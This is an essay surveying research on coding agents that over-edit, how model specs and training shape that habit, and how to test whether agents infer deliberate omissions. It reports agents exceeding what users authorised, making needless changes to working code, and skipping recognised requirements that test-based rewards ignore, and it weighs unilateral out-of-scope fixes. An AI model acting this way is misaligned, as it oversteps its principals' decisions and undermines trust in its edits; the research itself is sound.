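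OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, revised on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover, but must stay faithful to what people intend. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage on the limits of that judgement. If a model follows instructions only literally, it fails where people most need it, but if it "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", it replaces their judgement with its own. The model should therefore raise points the user may have overlooked and leave the decision to them.

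Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, reports that under the new version of the Model Spec, a model should state its assumption or ask when something is unclear or sensitive, or when an action would be expensive. For instance, an agent that pays bills automatically should check with the user if a supplier's bank details have changed. Preferences inferred from context must never override explicit instructions of equal or higher authority. An agent that has inferred that a user prefers bare scripts should still add retries when the user asks for them.

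The previous version (OpenAI, 2025) more strictly required a model to stay within the scope it had agreed with the user, with no exceptions even for an extra step that looked good for the user. If a wider scope would produce a much better result, the model had to tell the user and seek approval. Under this rule, an agent with permission only to fix the spaces couldn't add retries, however small *p* was. OpenAI also warned against asking users to confirm trivial actions, because they may get into the habit of approving everything. The calculation doesn't account for the way each needless question makes the answer to the next one less reliable.

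In the 2025 version, OpenAI told its models to minimize side effects, especially irreversible ones, and to prefer changes that are easy to undo. According to Mowshowitz, the new version turns this from a rule that users can't override into a default that they can. He regrets the change, but it should make little difference to a user who hasn't mentioned side effects.

These documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, and actual behaviour can differ. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, notes that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. Askell and colleagues admit something similar about Claude.

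### Fixed rules or judgement

Anthropic has recently moved from rules towards judgement in its coding agent, Claude Code. The agent's system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every request, used to include rules to write no comments by default and never more than one short line, and to create no planning or decision documents unless the user asked for them. *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) explains that the company replaced the rules on comments in July 2026 with an instruction to write code that "reads like the surrounding code" and to "match its comment density, naming, and idiom".

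The old rules existed because earlier models often wrote incorrect comments. But the rules were wrong for some requests, such as very complex code that needed a longer explanation, and they sometimes conflicted with the needs of the user or the project. Anthropic cut more than 80% of the prompt for its newer models and found no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. This is good evidence that the models no longer needed most of the rules to write working code, but weaker evidence about restraint, because code with a needless retry loop can still pass a test of whether it works.

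For the backup script, the surrounding code is a good guide to style. An agent that matches it will keep the short variable names and won't wrap a one-line fix in a new function. The surrounding code is less useful for deciding what the script should do, because if the script has been neglected, an agent that matches it will reproduce the neglect. Matching could also discourage the agent from adding a helpful comment. If the user explains that a bad disk should stop the script, a one-line comment recording this would help the next agent, even if the file has no other comments.

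Askell and colleagues generally prefer judgement to rules because rules can't anticipate every situation and do harm when applied where they don't serve their purpose. They favour rules where mistakes are very serious, where judgement may not be reliable enough, or where flexibility would invite manipulation. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) puts more weight on rules. It argues that intelligence alone can't settle which trade-offs to make, and that published rules let outsiders tell whether a model's behaviour is a mistake or a choice.

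OpenAI's argument most relevant to editing is that a clear default makes a model's behaviour more predictable, because the model rarely knows a user's full situation or what they will do with the result. This holds even if the model could work out a good answer with enough effort. Better reasoning also can't reveal why the author left the loop bare if nobody wrote the reason down. But an agent with good judgement should recognise that it lacks the information, and a rule can't specify which of a script's many gaps deserves a note.

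A sensible compromise is to let the agent judge which gaps to mention, but forbid it to add behaviour the user didn't request or approve, unless the requested change needs it. An instruction to preserve the original already reduces over-editing, though it doesn't eliminate it. The agent would also have to judge what the requested change needs, since a strict rule to preserve everything would protect the faulty copying command along with the deliberate stop.

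### Whether agents ask at the right moments

An agent that always asks will catch every ambiguous request, so a high rate of asking doesn't show good judgement. *CLEAT* (2026), which proposes a way to train agents to ask useful questions, therefore uses two measures on IN3, a set of vague and complete instructions. The trained agent asked a question for 85.6% of the vague instructions, and its decision about whether to ask was correct for 83.95% of all the instructions. Some methods with similar rates of asking differed a lot on the second measure, so they must have differed in how often they asked needless questions. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) describes another benchmark, HiL-Bench, which penalises both needless questions and failures to consult a human.

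Ordinary coding agents vary widely in how often they ask the user when instructions are incomplete. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) gave agents incomplete instructions for DevOps tasks, which involve deploying and running software. Anthropic's Haiku asked the user in 38.3% of runs with the agent software OpenCode and in 44.5% with Claude Code. DeepSeek-v4 asked in only 1.7% of runs and went ahead in 83.0%.

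How often an agent asks can depend as much on the surrounding software as on the model. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs with OpenAI's Codex software but only 10.5% with OpenCode, where it often did a trial run and stopped without asking. The study suggests this is because Codex gives the model an explicit tool for questioning the user. If that is right, developers could make agents ask more often without retraining them, though not necessarily at better moments. None of these three models was among the strongest by late 2026, so the exact rates are probably less informative than the differences between them.

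Agents that stopped almost never refused the task outright. They either asked a question or failed silently, and only a question lets the user supply what is missing. *AM-Bench* (2026) makes a similar distinction when it counts questions. An agent gets credit only if it explicitly asks the user or whoever controls it for something the task needs, such as information or permission. It gets no credit for private doubts or for simply stopping.

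AM-Bench also estimates how much a question would have helped. When an agent asks a question, the benchmark replaces the result of that run with the average of three runs in which the same agent had the full instructions. This may overestimate the benefit because it assumes that the user gives a complete answer and the agent uses it well. The cost calculation may also overestimate the benefit because it assumes that the user always knows the answer.

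What the agent asks about matters too. *Asking What Matters* (2026) used 700 incomplete software tasks to study which missing information affected success and which questions users could answer. A simulated user answered the agent's questions before it began work. The paper warns that extra questions can waste the user's effort without improving the result, partly because irrelevant answers clutter the model's context.

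The office manager probably can't say whether `cp` should retry after a temporary input/output error. It is much easier for the manager to say whether the backup disk ever disconnects for a moment, and whether the backup should stop when a file fails to copy so that the manager notices. Those two answers would nearly settle whether `cp` should retry, even if the manager has no idea what the author was thinking.

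Most tasks in these studies omit information that the agent needs to carry out the request. But the backup script request is clear, and the agent can complete it without knowing anything about retries. An agent that asks good questions about vague requests may therefore still not mention a gap in the artifact, because the gap doesn't prevent it from completing the task.

### Gaps that harm other people

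Security provides the best argument for filling a gap without asking. Suppose the office's records contain its clients' bank details, and the script creates each night's folder so that anyone on the office network can read it. One more line would restrict access to the account that runs the backup:

```bash
chmod 700 "$dest"
```

The clients aren't part of the conversation and can't protect themselves. The user may not understand a note about file permissions, or may ignore it because the clients would suffer the consequences. The author's intentions also matter less here, because an open folder exposes the clients whether or not the author meant to leave it open, while leaving out retries on purpose mainly affects the office.

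Illustrative figures make the case for adding the line look strong. Suppose the exposure does the clients 200 units of harm in either case, and mentioning it halves that. If nobody is available to answer a question, mentioning the problem leaves about 100 units of harm, while adding the line does at most 10. Askell and colleagues also want Claude to consider the interests of people it isn't working for, and a conscientious human engineer might well add the line.

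The main reply is that the agent may be wrong about the consequences, since it sees the script but usually not the rest of the office. The network drive may already restrict access, in which case the new line adds nothing. Or a second program, running under a different account, may copy each folder to another building every night. The new line would lock that program out, and the office might discover this only after a fire. An agent that makes such exceptions will also make them in thousands of other projects, where each owner has to check for changes they never requested. OpenAI's 2025 scope rule prohibited out-of-scope actions even when they seemed to benefit the user, and an agent can be just as wrong in believing that an action protects somebody else.

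The reply is convincing when the agent can reach someone who can decide. If asking still carries a penalty of 1, that is far less than the penalty for a mere mention, and asking is usually safer than a silent fix. The agent should put the warning at the top of its message, before any summary of the quotation marks, explain who could be harmed, and offer the one-line change ready to approve.

The agent is also partly responsible for what its edit will do. Until now, the script has stopped at the first file name with a space, so many records never reached the open folder. Once the agent fixes this, all the records will go there. It therefore has good reason to get an answer before deploying the repaired script, even though the user never mentioned security.

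If nobody can answer, the agent can often leave the repaired script switched off until somebody can, though the office then goes another night without a complete backup. The case for acting alone is strongest when waiting would also do serious harm and the protective change is small, easy to undo and clearly reported. A strict scope rule would forbid acting alone even then, which would occasionally be a mistake. Such a rule may still be better for agents that often misjudge which protections are necessary, as those in Luo and colleagues' study did.

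### When the user and the author disagree

So far, the user has had no view on retries. Suppose the user asks the agent to add them, and the agent finds the comment "no retries, a bad disk should stop this". The agent now knows that the omission was deliberate, but not whether it should add retries anyway.

If the user is responsible for the script, their request should normally take priority over the comment. Askell and colleagues tell Claude to treat instructions in material it comes across, such as a document, as information, unlike instructions from the people it works for. The agent should therefore treat the comment as information the user may not have, rather than as an order from its author. It should explain the author's reason and then respect the user's decision, much as Askell and colleagues want Claude to voice its concerns about a bug fix and still do it the user's way.

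Often the agent can satisfy both people. This version tries a failed copy once more but keeps the early warning:

```bash
cp "$f" "$dest" || {
    echo "first copy failed: $f"
    sleep 5
    cp "$f" "$dest"
}
```

A brief network failure no longer ruins the night's backup. If the second attempt also fails, `set -e` still stops the script. The first failure leaves a message, so anyone who reads the output will notice a disk that is starting to go bad.

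But the user may not have the authority to overrule the author. If five offices share the script and the author still maintains it, a user in one office can reasonably ask for retries in a local copy. To change the shared version, the agent should propose the edit to the author and include the user's reason.

Authorship matters more for a story than for a backup script. A magazine editor might ask an agent to correct the spelling in a story that never describes its central event, and then to "make the ending clearer". The editor can decide what the magazine prints, but the story will appear under the writer's name. The agent can draft a clearer ending as a suggestion, separate from the spelling corrections, so the writer can turn it down.

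## How does training shape the habit of adding, and can it teach the inference?

Researchers have suggested four causes for language models' habit of adding. The evidence is strongest for rewards based only on passing tests, because two teams trained models with such rewards and saw the models' edits become less precise. The evidence is weaker for a shortage of deletions in training data, a bias inherited from people, and a preference for long answers among the people or models that rate them.

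Other experiments show that training can also make edits much smaller. None was designed to teach a model to judge whether an omission like the backup script's missing retries was deliberate, and a model can learn to make small edits without learning to make that judgment.

### Rewards for passing tests

In reinforcement learning for code, a model typically makes several attempts at each task, and training makes the attempts that score above the group's average more likely. If the score depends only on the tests, a one-line repair and a 60-line repair that both pass get the same score. When every attempt passes, none scores above average, so training does not favor smaller repairs.

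Ke, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B this way in *QiMeng-PRepair*. They also counted how many repairs were minimal, meaning they passed the tests and changed no more than the reference repair did. In Python, the share of repairs that passed rose from 86% to 90%, but the minimal share fell from 61% to 47%. In Verilog, a language for designing chips, the passing share rose from 57% to 68%, but the minimal share fell from 37% to 8%. Ke and colleagues think the model learned to make large changes that happened to produce a correct solution, without locating the error.

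*PreciseCoder* (Zhan, Chai and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with newer models and tasks from the *Precise Debugging Benchmark*. It also asked the models to fix 1,512 programs that were already correct. The table shows each model before and after training on tests alone. Precision is again the share of changed lines that the fixes needed.

| Model | Precision | Lines edited per task | Correct programs left unchanged |
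|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 36% → 30% | 15.3 → 13.8 | 31% → 19% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 44% → 42% | 13.7 → 11.9 | 37% → 31% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 50% → 43% | 7.4 → 7.9 | 31% → 27% |

All three models fixed more bugs after training, but they also became more likely to "repair" working code. Every training task contained a bug, so training never penalised a model for always changing something. The effect on edit size is less clear. On these held-out tasks, the two smaller models edited slightly fewer lines than before, although the 4B model's edits had doubled in size late in training.

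Zhan and colleagues call the test-only reward the root cause of both over-editing and imagined bugs. Their results show that the reward makes the habit worse, but not where the habit came from. All three models edited too much before this training began, and their developers' own post-training may have included similar rewards.

The habit isn't confined to small models. GPT-5.6 Sol left only 48% of the correct programs unchanged, and its edits broke 9%. The request to fix the code implied that something was wrong, so these figures probably overstate how often the model would alter working code unprompted.

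### Too few deletions in the training data

Ebrahimi and colleagues suggest that models avoid deleting code because post-training gives them too little practice at it. They tested a remedy on a 7B model by adding 12,821 examples of deletion to its coding data. The examples made up only 0.7% of the training text. For comparison, a second copy of the model had the same training without them.

On CanItDelete, their benchmark of edits that only remove code, the share of attempts that left some of the unwanted code in place fell from 80.4% to 66.5%. Correct edits accounted for 7.2 points of that 13.9-point drop. In the other 6.7 points, the model removed all the unwanted code but made another mistake, usually deleting too much. The model also solved 30.7% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, up from 25.4%, although the added examples weren't aimed at that benchmark.

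Practice helps, at least in one small model. This only modestly supports the proposed cause, a shortage of deletions in training data, because practice can improve a skill regardless of why it was weak. Ebrahimi and colleagues present the shortage as a hypothesis, and the companies that make frontier models don't publish how many deletions their data contains.

If training data has too few examples of people clearing out old code, the shortage may get worse. Ebrahimi and colleagues cite the company GitClear's analysis of 623 million code changes, which found that edits removing or updating code more than a year old fell by 74% after 2023. Models trained on recent code would then learn from fewer such examples.

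### A bias inherited from people

People also tend to add things. In *People systematically overlook subtractive changes* (2021), Adams, Converse and colleagues ran eight experiments in which removing something was a good solution. Participants were less likely to find that solution if nothing in the task hinted at removal, if they had only one try, or if they had to keep other things in mind.

In one task, participants had to strengthen a Lego platform that stood on a single support. They could add bricks at ten cents each or remove the support for free, so that the platform sat flat on the base below. One of the researchers, Leidy Klotz, said in an interview for the University of Virginia's *When It Comes to Problem-Solving* that about 60% of people add bricks under normal conditions. The entry *People systematically overlook subtractive changes* in FORRT's replication database lists one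 successful replication, in which participants came up with 1,155 ideas for adding and 297 for removing. *People overlook subtractive changes differently depending on age, culture, and task* (Juvrud, Myers and Nyström, 2024) found that the bias varied with all three.

A model that learns from human writing could pick up the habit of adding. *More is More* (Santagata and De Nobili, 2024) tested models of the time for this habit. One task was to make two Lego towers, of five and four bricks, the same height. GPT-3.5 Turbo added a brick in 76% of its valid answers and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in all of them, but Llama 3.1 70B removed one 98% of the time. Another task was to turn "abb" into a palindrome by adding or removing one letter. Llama 3.1 405B answered "abba" 98% of the time, though "bb" is just as good.

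These results are weak evidence about why models over-edit. "Abba" is a familiar word, and when the starting string was "abab", the same Llama model removed a letter in about a third of its answers. Santagata and De Nobili also told every model to imagine being "a regular person" taking part in a scientific study. A model that followed this instruction well would show human biases even if it didn't have them when editing code.

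Newer evidence suggests that models struggle with deletions partly because they have trouble knowing where a deletion should stop. People remove more when reminded that they can, but on CanItDelete, a firmer instruction to delete barely helped models. Giving them the exact lines to delete did help. A human bias in the training text may still contribute, but no experiment has isolated its effect on editing.

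### Raters who prefer longer answers

Many chat models learn from people's choices between pairs of answers. Developers train a reward model on these choices to predict what people would prefer, then use its scores in reinforcement learning. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) describes earlier work in which reward models learned to score longer answers higher even when the extra text didn't help. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), which collects research on such biases, reinforcement learning can greatly amplify a slight preference for length in the original choices.

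Recent reward models don't all favour longer answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) had reward models choose between correct and incorrect solutions to school maths problems. An older model, based on DeBERTa, picked the correct solution 84% of the time when it was wordy but only 50% when it was concise. The newer Skywork-Qwen-8B did better when the correct solution was concise (85%) than when it was wordy (71%). Developers also use language models as judges, and *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that most of the five it tested leaned towards longer answers, while Claude Sonnet 4 preferred shorter ones.

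There is good evidence of length bias in chat, but very little that it causes over-editing. A rater who reads a finished answer may not see what the model changed, whereas the developers in Luo and colleagues' study could see the changes and marked down needless protection. A preference for completeness may matter more than a preference for length. In *Judging the Judges*, when the longer answer was also more complete, all five judges correctly chose it at least 88% of the time. But a judge comparing two backup scripts could easily count a retry loop as completeness.

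Correcting for length can also make reward models less accurate. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites an experiment in which two such corrections lowered the models' overall accuracy and more than doubled their failures on questions where people wanted the longer answer.

### Training models to make smaller edits

Zhu and colleagues tried to train over-editing out of Qwen3-4B. They planted between one and ten bugs in each of 4,141 programs and scored each repair like this:

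```text
reward = 0.1 − excess     if the repair passes the tests
reward = −0.2             if it fails
```

Excess is measured as before. The earlier one-token fix padded with 50 extra tokens had an excess of 0.33, so its reward would be −0.23, slightly worse than failing. A perfect minimal repair gets 0.1.

Zhu and colleagues compared this with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitated the exact reversal of each planted bug. They trained on bugs from 14 families, then tested both methods on 20 other kinds, such as swapping `min` with `max` or `break` with `continue`. Pass@1 is the share of programs the model repaired on its first attempt.

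| Training | Pass@1, familiar bugs | Pass@1, new bugs | Excess, new bugs | General coding score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.932 | 0.458 | −0.008 | 17.7% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.802 | 0.782 | 0.050 | 33.2% |

The fine-tuned model was excellent at undoing the kinds of damage it had seen in training but poor at everything else. Its general coding score had been 32.6% before training, so it also lost much of its wider ability. It had probably learned a list of reversals, which is enough to imitate the training answers. Its tiny excess on new bugs was measured only on the repairs that worked.

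In reinforcement learning, the model wrote its own repairs and received only a score for each, so it had no answers to copy. A preference for small working repairs applies to any bug, which would explain why this model did almost as well on new bugs as on familiar ones. The penalty for size mattered, because the same training with a reward for correctness alone left an excess of 0.189. The preference also carried over to real Java bugs, where the model's excess fell from 0.114 to 0.060, although it could repair only about 7% of them.

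Zhu and colleagues got nearly the same result by training only a small set of added weights. They conclude that minimal editing is more a stylistic preference than a new coding skill.

Other teams have designed different rewards. Ke and colleagues penalise large edits only on tasks where the model already succeeds often enough, so that it learns to fix a bug before it learns to keep the edit small. This raised the share of repairs that were minimal to 82% in Python and 68% in Verilog, and slightly more repairs passed than under the test-only reward. *CROCODIL* (2026) multiplies a score for similarity to the original by a score for completing the task.

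Zhan and colleagues object that edit size is a poor basis for reward. In the repairs their two smaller models attempted, smaller edits were only weakly correlated with passing the tests (0.13 and 0.14). They reward precision instead. For each planted bug, they put the model's change into an otherwise correct program and see whether the tests pass. Lines that the fix didn't need lower the score. The 4B model trained this way edited 3.0 lines per task, compared with 13.8 under the test-only reward, and repaired just as many programs.

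It also left 48% of the correct programs unchanged, up from 31% before training, although it was never given a correct program in training. In its written reasoning about correct programs, the 9B version raised possible bugs about six times as often as before training. It left 68% of programs unchanged in the quarter where it raised the most possible bugs, compared with 21% in the quarter where it raised the fewest. This suggests that it leaves correct programs alone because it checks possible bugs and rules them out, though the evidence is only a correlation.

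A model can also gain some of this discipline by reading another model's reasoning. When Zhan and colleagues gave the 9B model's reasoning to GPT-5.6 Sol, a far stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol's precision rose by 4.6 points without further training.

Liang and colleagues fine-tuned six small models on real developers' edits to AI-suggested code. On their 15 test problems, these models changed an average of 1.5 lines that should have stayed the same, compared with 3.5 for leading models. The study compared different models rather than the same models before and after training, so it doesn't show that fine-tuning halved the number of these changes.

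The fine-tuned models also relied too much on developers' edits. In 26% of their errors, they left the code as it was after the developer's first edit, although it needed more changes. They left more alone after training, but they were worse at inferring the developer's intent. The best of them scored 0.53 for following that intent, while the best leading model scored 0.71.

### Why a reward for small edits doesn't teach intent

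Suppose a training set contains the backup script twice. One copy comes from the author who wanted disk errors to stop the backup, and the other from the author who never thought about retries. In both cases the user asks for a more reliable backup, and the tests check only that files with spaces in their names are copied. Under Zhu and colleagues' reward, the best answer for both scripts is to add only the quotation marks.

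A model can't learn to use evidence about what an author wanted if its reward doesn't depend on what the author wanted. If the first script had a comment explaining why it has no retries, the scores wouldn't change, so the model would gain nothing by reading the comment. It would learn to leave retries out of both scripts, and the forgetful author's office would keep losing backups.

When Zhu and colleagues rewarded small edits and ignored the test results altogether, the model still repaired 77.5% of the programs with new bugs. This shows how far edit size was serving as a proxy for correctness. They attribute the result mainly to how they built their data, in which every correct repair was small. That is reasonable for planted bugs, but the right response to a real request isn't guaranteed to be small.

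The other experiments have a similar limit. After training, Ebrahimi and colleagues' model deleted more of what it should have, but also more of what it shouldn't have. Liang and colleagues' models deferred to developers even when the developers hadn't finished. Training of this kind can change how readily a model adds, deletes or defers in general, but judging intent requires it to add more in some cases and less in others that look almost the same.

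Zhan and colleagues' results are more encouraging. Their models fixed more bugs than before training and left more correct programs alone, so they had become better at telling broken code from working code. They also improved in a situation that the training had never included. Perhaps a model that learns to check each of its edits would also start to check whether the author wanted them.

But the two judgements rely on different evidence. A model can trace through a program and compare the result with the specification, and during training, a test can check whether the model's judgement was right. Tracing through the backup script will show that it stops when a copy fails, but not whether anyone wanted it to.

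### Signals that might teach the inference

To teach the inference, a reward has to depend on what the author wanted. That signal could come from at least four sources, none of which has been tested for this purpose.

Developers could train a model on rejected contributions and the maintainers' reasons for rejecting them, so that it learns to predict whether a project wants a proposed feature and why. Some maintainers do give useful reasons. Ebrahimi and colleagues cite a review of 296 AI-written contributions that had already passed their tests, in which maintainers complained about verbosity and departures from the project's conventions. But most rejections come without a reason, and few in Ehsani and colleagues' sample were about unwanted features. The rest would teach the model about failed builds, duplicated work and code that looks machine-made. A model trained this way could become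 very good at getting contributions accepted without learning much about why a feature was missing.

Edits that somebody later reverted are easier to collect. If an agent adds a retry loop in March and the office deletes it in April, the training can penalise the addition. What people did with an edit after using it for a while is better evidence than a quick rating. The likely problem is that an edit can survive for bad reasons. Additions to a script that nobody reads would look like successes because nobody would revert them, and so would a loop that hides a failing disk, until the disk stopped working. People also revert good changes, for example when they clash with a release. Developers could limit the training to code that people were actively maintaining, but then the model would learn little about scripts like this one.

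A third possibility is to train the model on a document that explains the principles behind minimal designs: why authors leave things out, how to recognise when they have done so, and when to ask. The document would include worked examples that apply these reasons. Such principles could cover stories and sketches as well as code, which a reward based on tests can't. But the model might learn to explain a principle without following it, as happened with the security check in *When Talk Isn't Code*. If another model judges whether each edit follows the principle, that model's biases will affect the training, including any tendency to treat additions as completeness.

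Matched pairs address the problem most directly. For example, the request for a more reliable backup can be presented with two different histories of the backup script. In one, a past change removed a retry loop because it had hidden a dying disk. In the other, the author notes that the script is a first version, not yet tried on the network drive. The reward favours keeping the immediate stop in the first case and adding retries in the second. A model that always adds or never adds is right half the time, so it has to use the history to do better.

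The closest existing test uses a mixture of broken and correct programs, where the right response also depends on the case. Zhan and colleagues report that adding correct programs to the training made repairs more precise as well. Unlike matched pairs, which differ only in what surrounds the code, these cases differ in the code itself.

The pairs would probably fail by teaching shortcuts. Anyone who writes thousands of them will fall into patterns, and a model may learn to add things whenever it sees "first version" and to hold back whenever it sees "removed". It would then do well in training but misread a script whose only clue is that the office's web scripts retry and its disk scripts don't. Zhu and colleagues' fine-tuned model failed in much the same way when the bugs changed. Developers could reduce the risk by using reinforcement learning, by taking the histories from real projects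 whose authors can confirm what they meant, and by keeping whole types of clue out of the training. They should also include pairs in which the history doesn't reveal the purpose and the best response is to ask, or the model will learn that the history always contains an answer.

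## How could the inference be tested?

Matched pairs could be used to test a model, not only to train it, as long as the model hasn't seen the test pairs before. Both cases in a pair have the same artifact and request, but the context shows that the omission was deliberate in one and accidental in the other.

No published benchmark seems to test design intent in this way, though several have parts worth borrowing.

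### A pair for the backup script

In both versions, the agent gets the office's 40-line script and the request "Please make the nightly backup more reliable." The versions differ only in the author's note stored with the script.

| | Deliberate omission | Accidental omission |
|---|---|---|
| Author's note | "The rewrite dropped the retry loop. It had hidden the old disk's errors until the disk died." | "The rewrite dropped the retry loop. I hadn't noticed until a one-second network error stopped the backup." |
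| Best edit | Quote the file names and keep the stop at the first failed copy | Quote the file names, retry a failed copy, and stop if it fails again |

Both correct answers include the quotation marks, so a model that does nothing is always wrong. Both notes open with the same sentence, so a model can't succeed by looking for "dropped" or "retry loop".

A third version should contain only that opening sentence. The author's intent is then unclear from the note, so the best response is to fix the file names and ask about retries, or at least mention them.

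A program can score the edits by running each repaired script with a fake `cp` that fails once on the fourth file and then works. If the script tries that file once and stops, the agent has left the script without a retry. If it tries again, the agent has added one. If it moves on to the fifth file without having copied the fourth, the agent has broken the script in either version.

### Telling discrimination from reluctance

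Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception, separates how well someone tells two cases apart from how readily they say yes. Here, filling an accidental gap is a hit and filling a deliberate one is a false alarm. The standard measure of discrimination is d-prime:

```text
d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)
```

The function *z* converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A proportion of 0.5 becomes 0, and 0.9 becomes 1.28. A model that can't tell the cases apart has a d-prime of 0, however often it adds things.

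Suppose two models each take a test of 100 pairs:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental gaps filled | 90 of 100 | 15 of 100 |
| Deliberate gaps filled | 60 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| d′ | 1.282 − 0.253 = 1.03 | −1.036 + 1.282 = 0.25 |
| Correct decisions | 65% | 52.5% |

Model B fills only 25 gaps in 200 cases, compared with A's 150, so it would do better on a measure of excess editing. But B barely distinguishes the two kinds of gap. With 100 cases of each kind, its d-prime is uncertain by about 0.45 either way, so it may not distinguish them at all. Showing that its d-prime differs from zero would take more than 300 pairs.

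B could still be the safer model to use today. If filling a deliberate gap does 10 units of harm and leaving an accidental one unfilled does 2, as in the earlier example, A does 620 units of harm and B does 270. A model that never filled any gaps would do only 200, so B does less harm than A because it fills fewer gaps, not because it is better at telling which ones are deliberate.

A's ability to tell accidental gaps from deliberate ones is valuable because it is harder to change than reluctance to fill gaps. If a stricter prompt made A fill only 15 accidental gaps, as B does, and A's d-prime stayed the same, A would fill about 2 deliberate gaps compared with B's 10, under the usual assumption of two bell curves with equal spread. The harm would drop to about 190 units, slightly less than if A never filled a gap.

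A stricter score would count a pair only when the model gets both versions right. A would then score between 30 and 40 out of 100 and B between 5 and 15, depending on how each one's correct answers overlap. *GUIDE* (2026), a benchmark on assisting computer users, has a similarly strict measure. Models often picked a user's likely intention from a list, but their scores fell when they had to prefer it consistently over every alternative.

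### A prompt that changed only the reluctance

Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues came close to running such a test in *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026). They gave coding agents real reports of bugs that had already been fixed, so the right response was to leave the code alone. In 150 other tasks, the code contained a weaker model's failed repair and still needed work. One prompt contained only the bug report, while another included instructions to reproduce the bug first and make no changes if it was gone.

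The first two columns of figures below come from their results, and d-prime is calculated from those two columns. A hit is an edit to code that still needed editing.

| Agent and prompt | Edited half-fixed code | Edited fixed code | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, report only | 29.3% | 35.0% | −0.16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, may leave code alone | 18.7% | 19.5% | −0.03 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, report only | 22.7% | 39.5% | −0.48 |
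| GPT-5.4 mini, may leave code alone | 6.4% | 11.5% | −0.32 |

With the second prompt, the agents edited less everywhere, and neither was better than chance at saving its edits for the code that needed them. Their judgement would seem greatly improved only to someone who looked at the fixed code alone. The prompt didn't reduce their success on ordinary unfixed bugs, so the difficulty lay in telling fixed code from code that merely looked fixed.

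The negative values may reflect the harder bugs in the half-fixed tasks rather than the agents having it backwards. The agents could solve only about a quarter of those bugs even without the failed repair. Matched pairs avoid this problem by using the same artifact for both versions.

### Noticing, inferring and acting

*ANCHOR* (2026), a benchmark on whether coding agents respect constraints, uses a language model to sort failures by cause: the agent didn't notice the constraint, misunderstood it, or understood it but broke it in favour of another goal. A test of design intent can directly measure whether a model notices, understands and follows a constraint, using a fresh copy of the model for each step so that a question about retries, for example, doesn't influence the edit.

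To test noticing, the tester can ask one copy of the agent what happens when a file fails to copy, and check the agent's log to see whether it opened the author's note. Looking at such evidence seems to matter. In Gloaguen and colleagues' tests, Sonnet 4.6 checked the version history in 63.8% of the runs where it correctly left already-fixed code alone, compared with 31.4% of the runs where it made needless edits.

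In the inference test, another copy of the AI reads the script and the note and estimates the probability that the author would want retries. The estimate should be much higher for the accidental version. In the action test, a third copy edits the script, and the fake `cp` shows what that copy did.

If a model's estimates are 0.2 and 0.9 but it adds a retry loop both times, more practice at inference probably won't help. Gloaguen and colleagues found a similar gap between what a model recognises and what it does. Under each of two prompts, Sonnet 4.6 recognised that the bug was already fixed in about 80% of runs. It left the code alone in 80.5% of cases when the prompt offered that as an option, but in only 65.5% when the prompt just told it to reproduce the bug and fix it. *TestJack* (2026), which audits coding benchmarks, suggests that agents may skip a requirement they have recognised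 because rewards based on tests give no credit for behaviour that the tests don't check.

Asking the agent to explain its edit is a poor substitute for these measurements, because an agent can make the right decision and give the wrong reason for it. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) examined the reasons models gave when they correctly rejected faulty code. In one case, a model described the symptom accurately but attributed it to missing logic, when the code misused a value. Gloaguen and colleagues found that agents' written reasoning misled the model they used to classify the agents' behaviour, so they withheld it from that model.

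A better check uses matched pairs, two versions of a task that differ only in the wording of a note. Suppose an agent says it left retries out of a loop because, according to the note, they had hidden the old disk's errors. It should then add retries when the note is about something else. If it leaves them out in both versions, the note probably wasn't the reason.

### Establishing what the author intended

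The test needs a correct answer for each version, which the artifact alone can't provide. *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (2026) notes that a code change often comes with a title, a summary and discussion between engineers, which can help approximate its purpose. But small decisions leave few such records. According to *Lore*, projects most often lose track of decisions about details, such as how one function handles errors or which alternatives someone considered for a module's retry logic.

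Project labels are also unreliable. *An Empirical Study on Improving LLM-Based Issue Classification through Domain-Informed Analysis* (2026) cites an inspection of more than 7,000 reports in which 33.8% of those labelled as bugs weren't about correcting faults. A tester who treated every "bug: no retries" label as proof that retries were left out by accident would mislabel some deliberate designs.

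Tests also cannot reveal what a developer wanted. Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, removed blocks of code from finished patches one at a time and reran the tests. By this measure, 33% of the blocks in developers' own patches were unnecessary, though the developers had presumably written most of them for a reason.

One remedy is to commission the artifacts: a tester could ask programmers to write short scripts for realistic situations, then interview them the same day about what they left out. This gives reliable answers but somewhat artificial scripts. The other examples can come from real projects, if the tester uses only omissions for which a note written at the time agrees with the author's own account. The tester writes the invented half of each pair and so knows the intention behind it, much as Zhu and colleagues know the smallest repair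 of a bug they planted.

### Clues that give the answer away

A test meant to measure inference may only measure reading if the prompt gives away the answer. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents harmless jobs, such as tidying a folder that also held the only copy of some passwords, and recorded whether they did more than the user had authorised. When a paragraph in the prompt spelled out what was allowed, Claude Code never overstepped in the paired scenarios. When the researchers deleted only that paragraph, it overstepped in 17.1% of them. Similarly, a note saying "do not add retries" would make the deliberate version of the backup script too easy.

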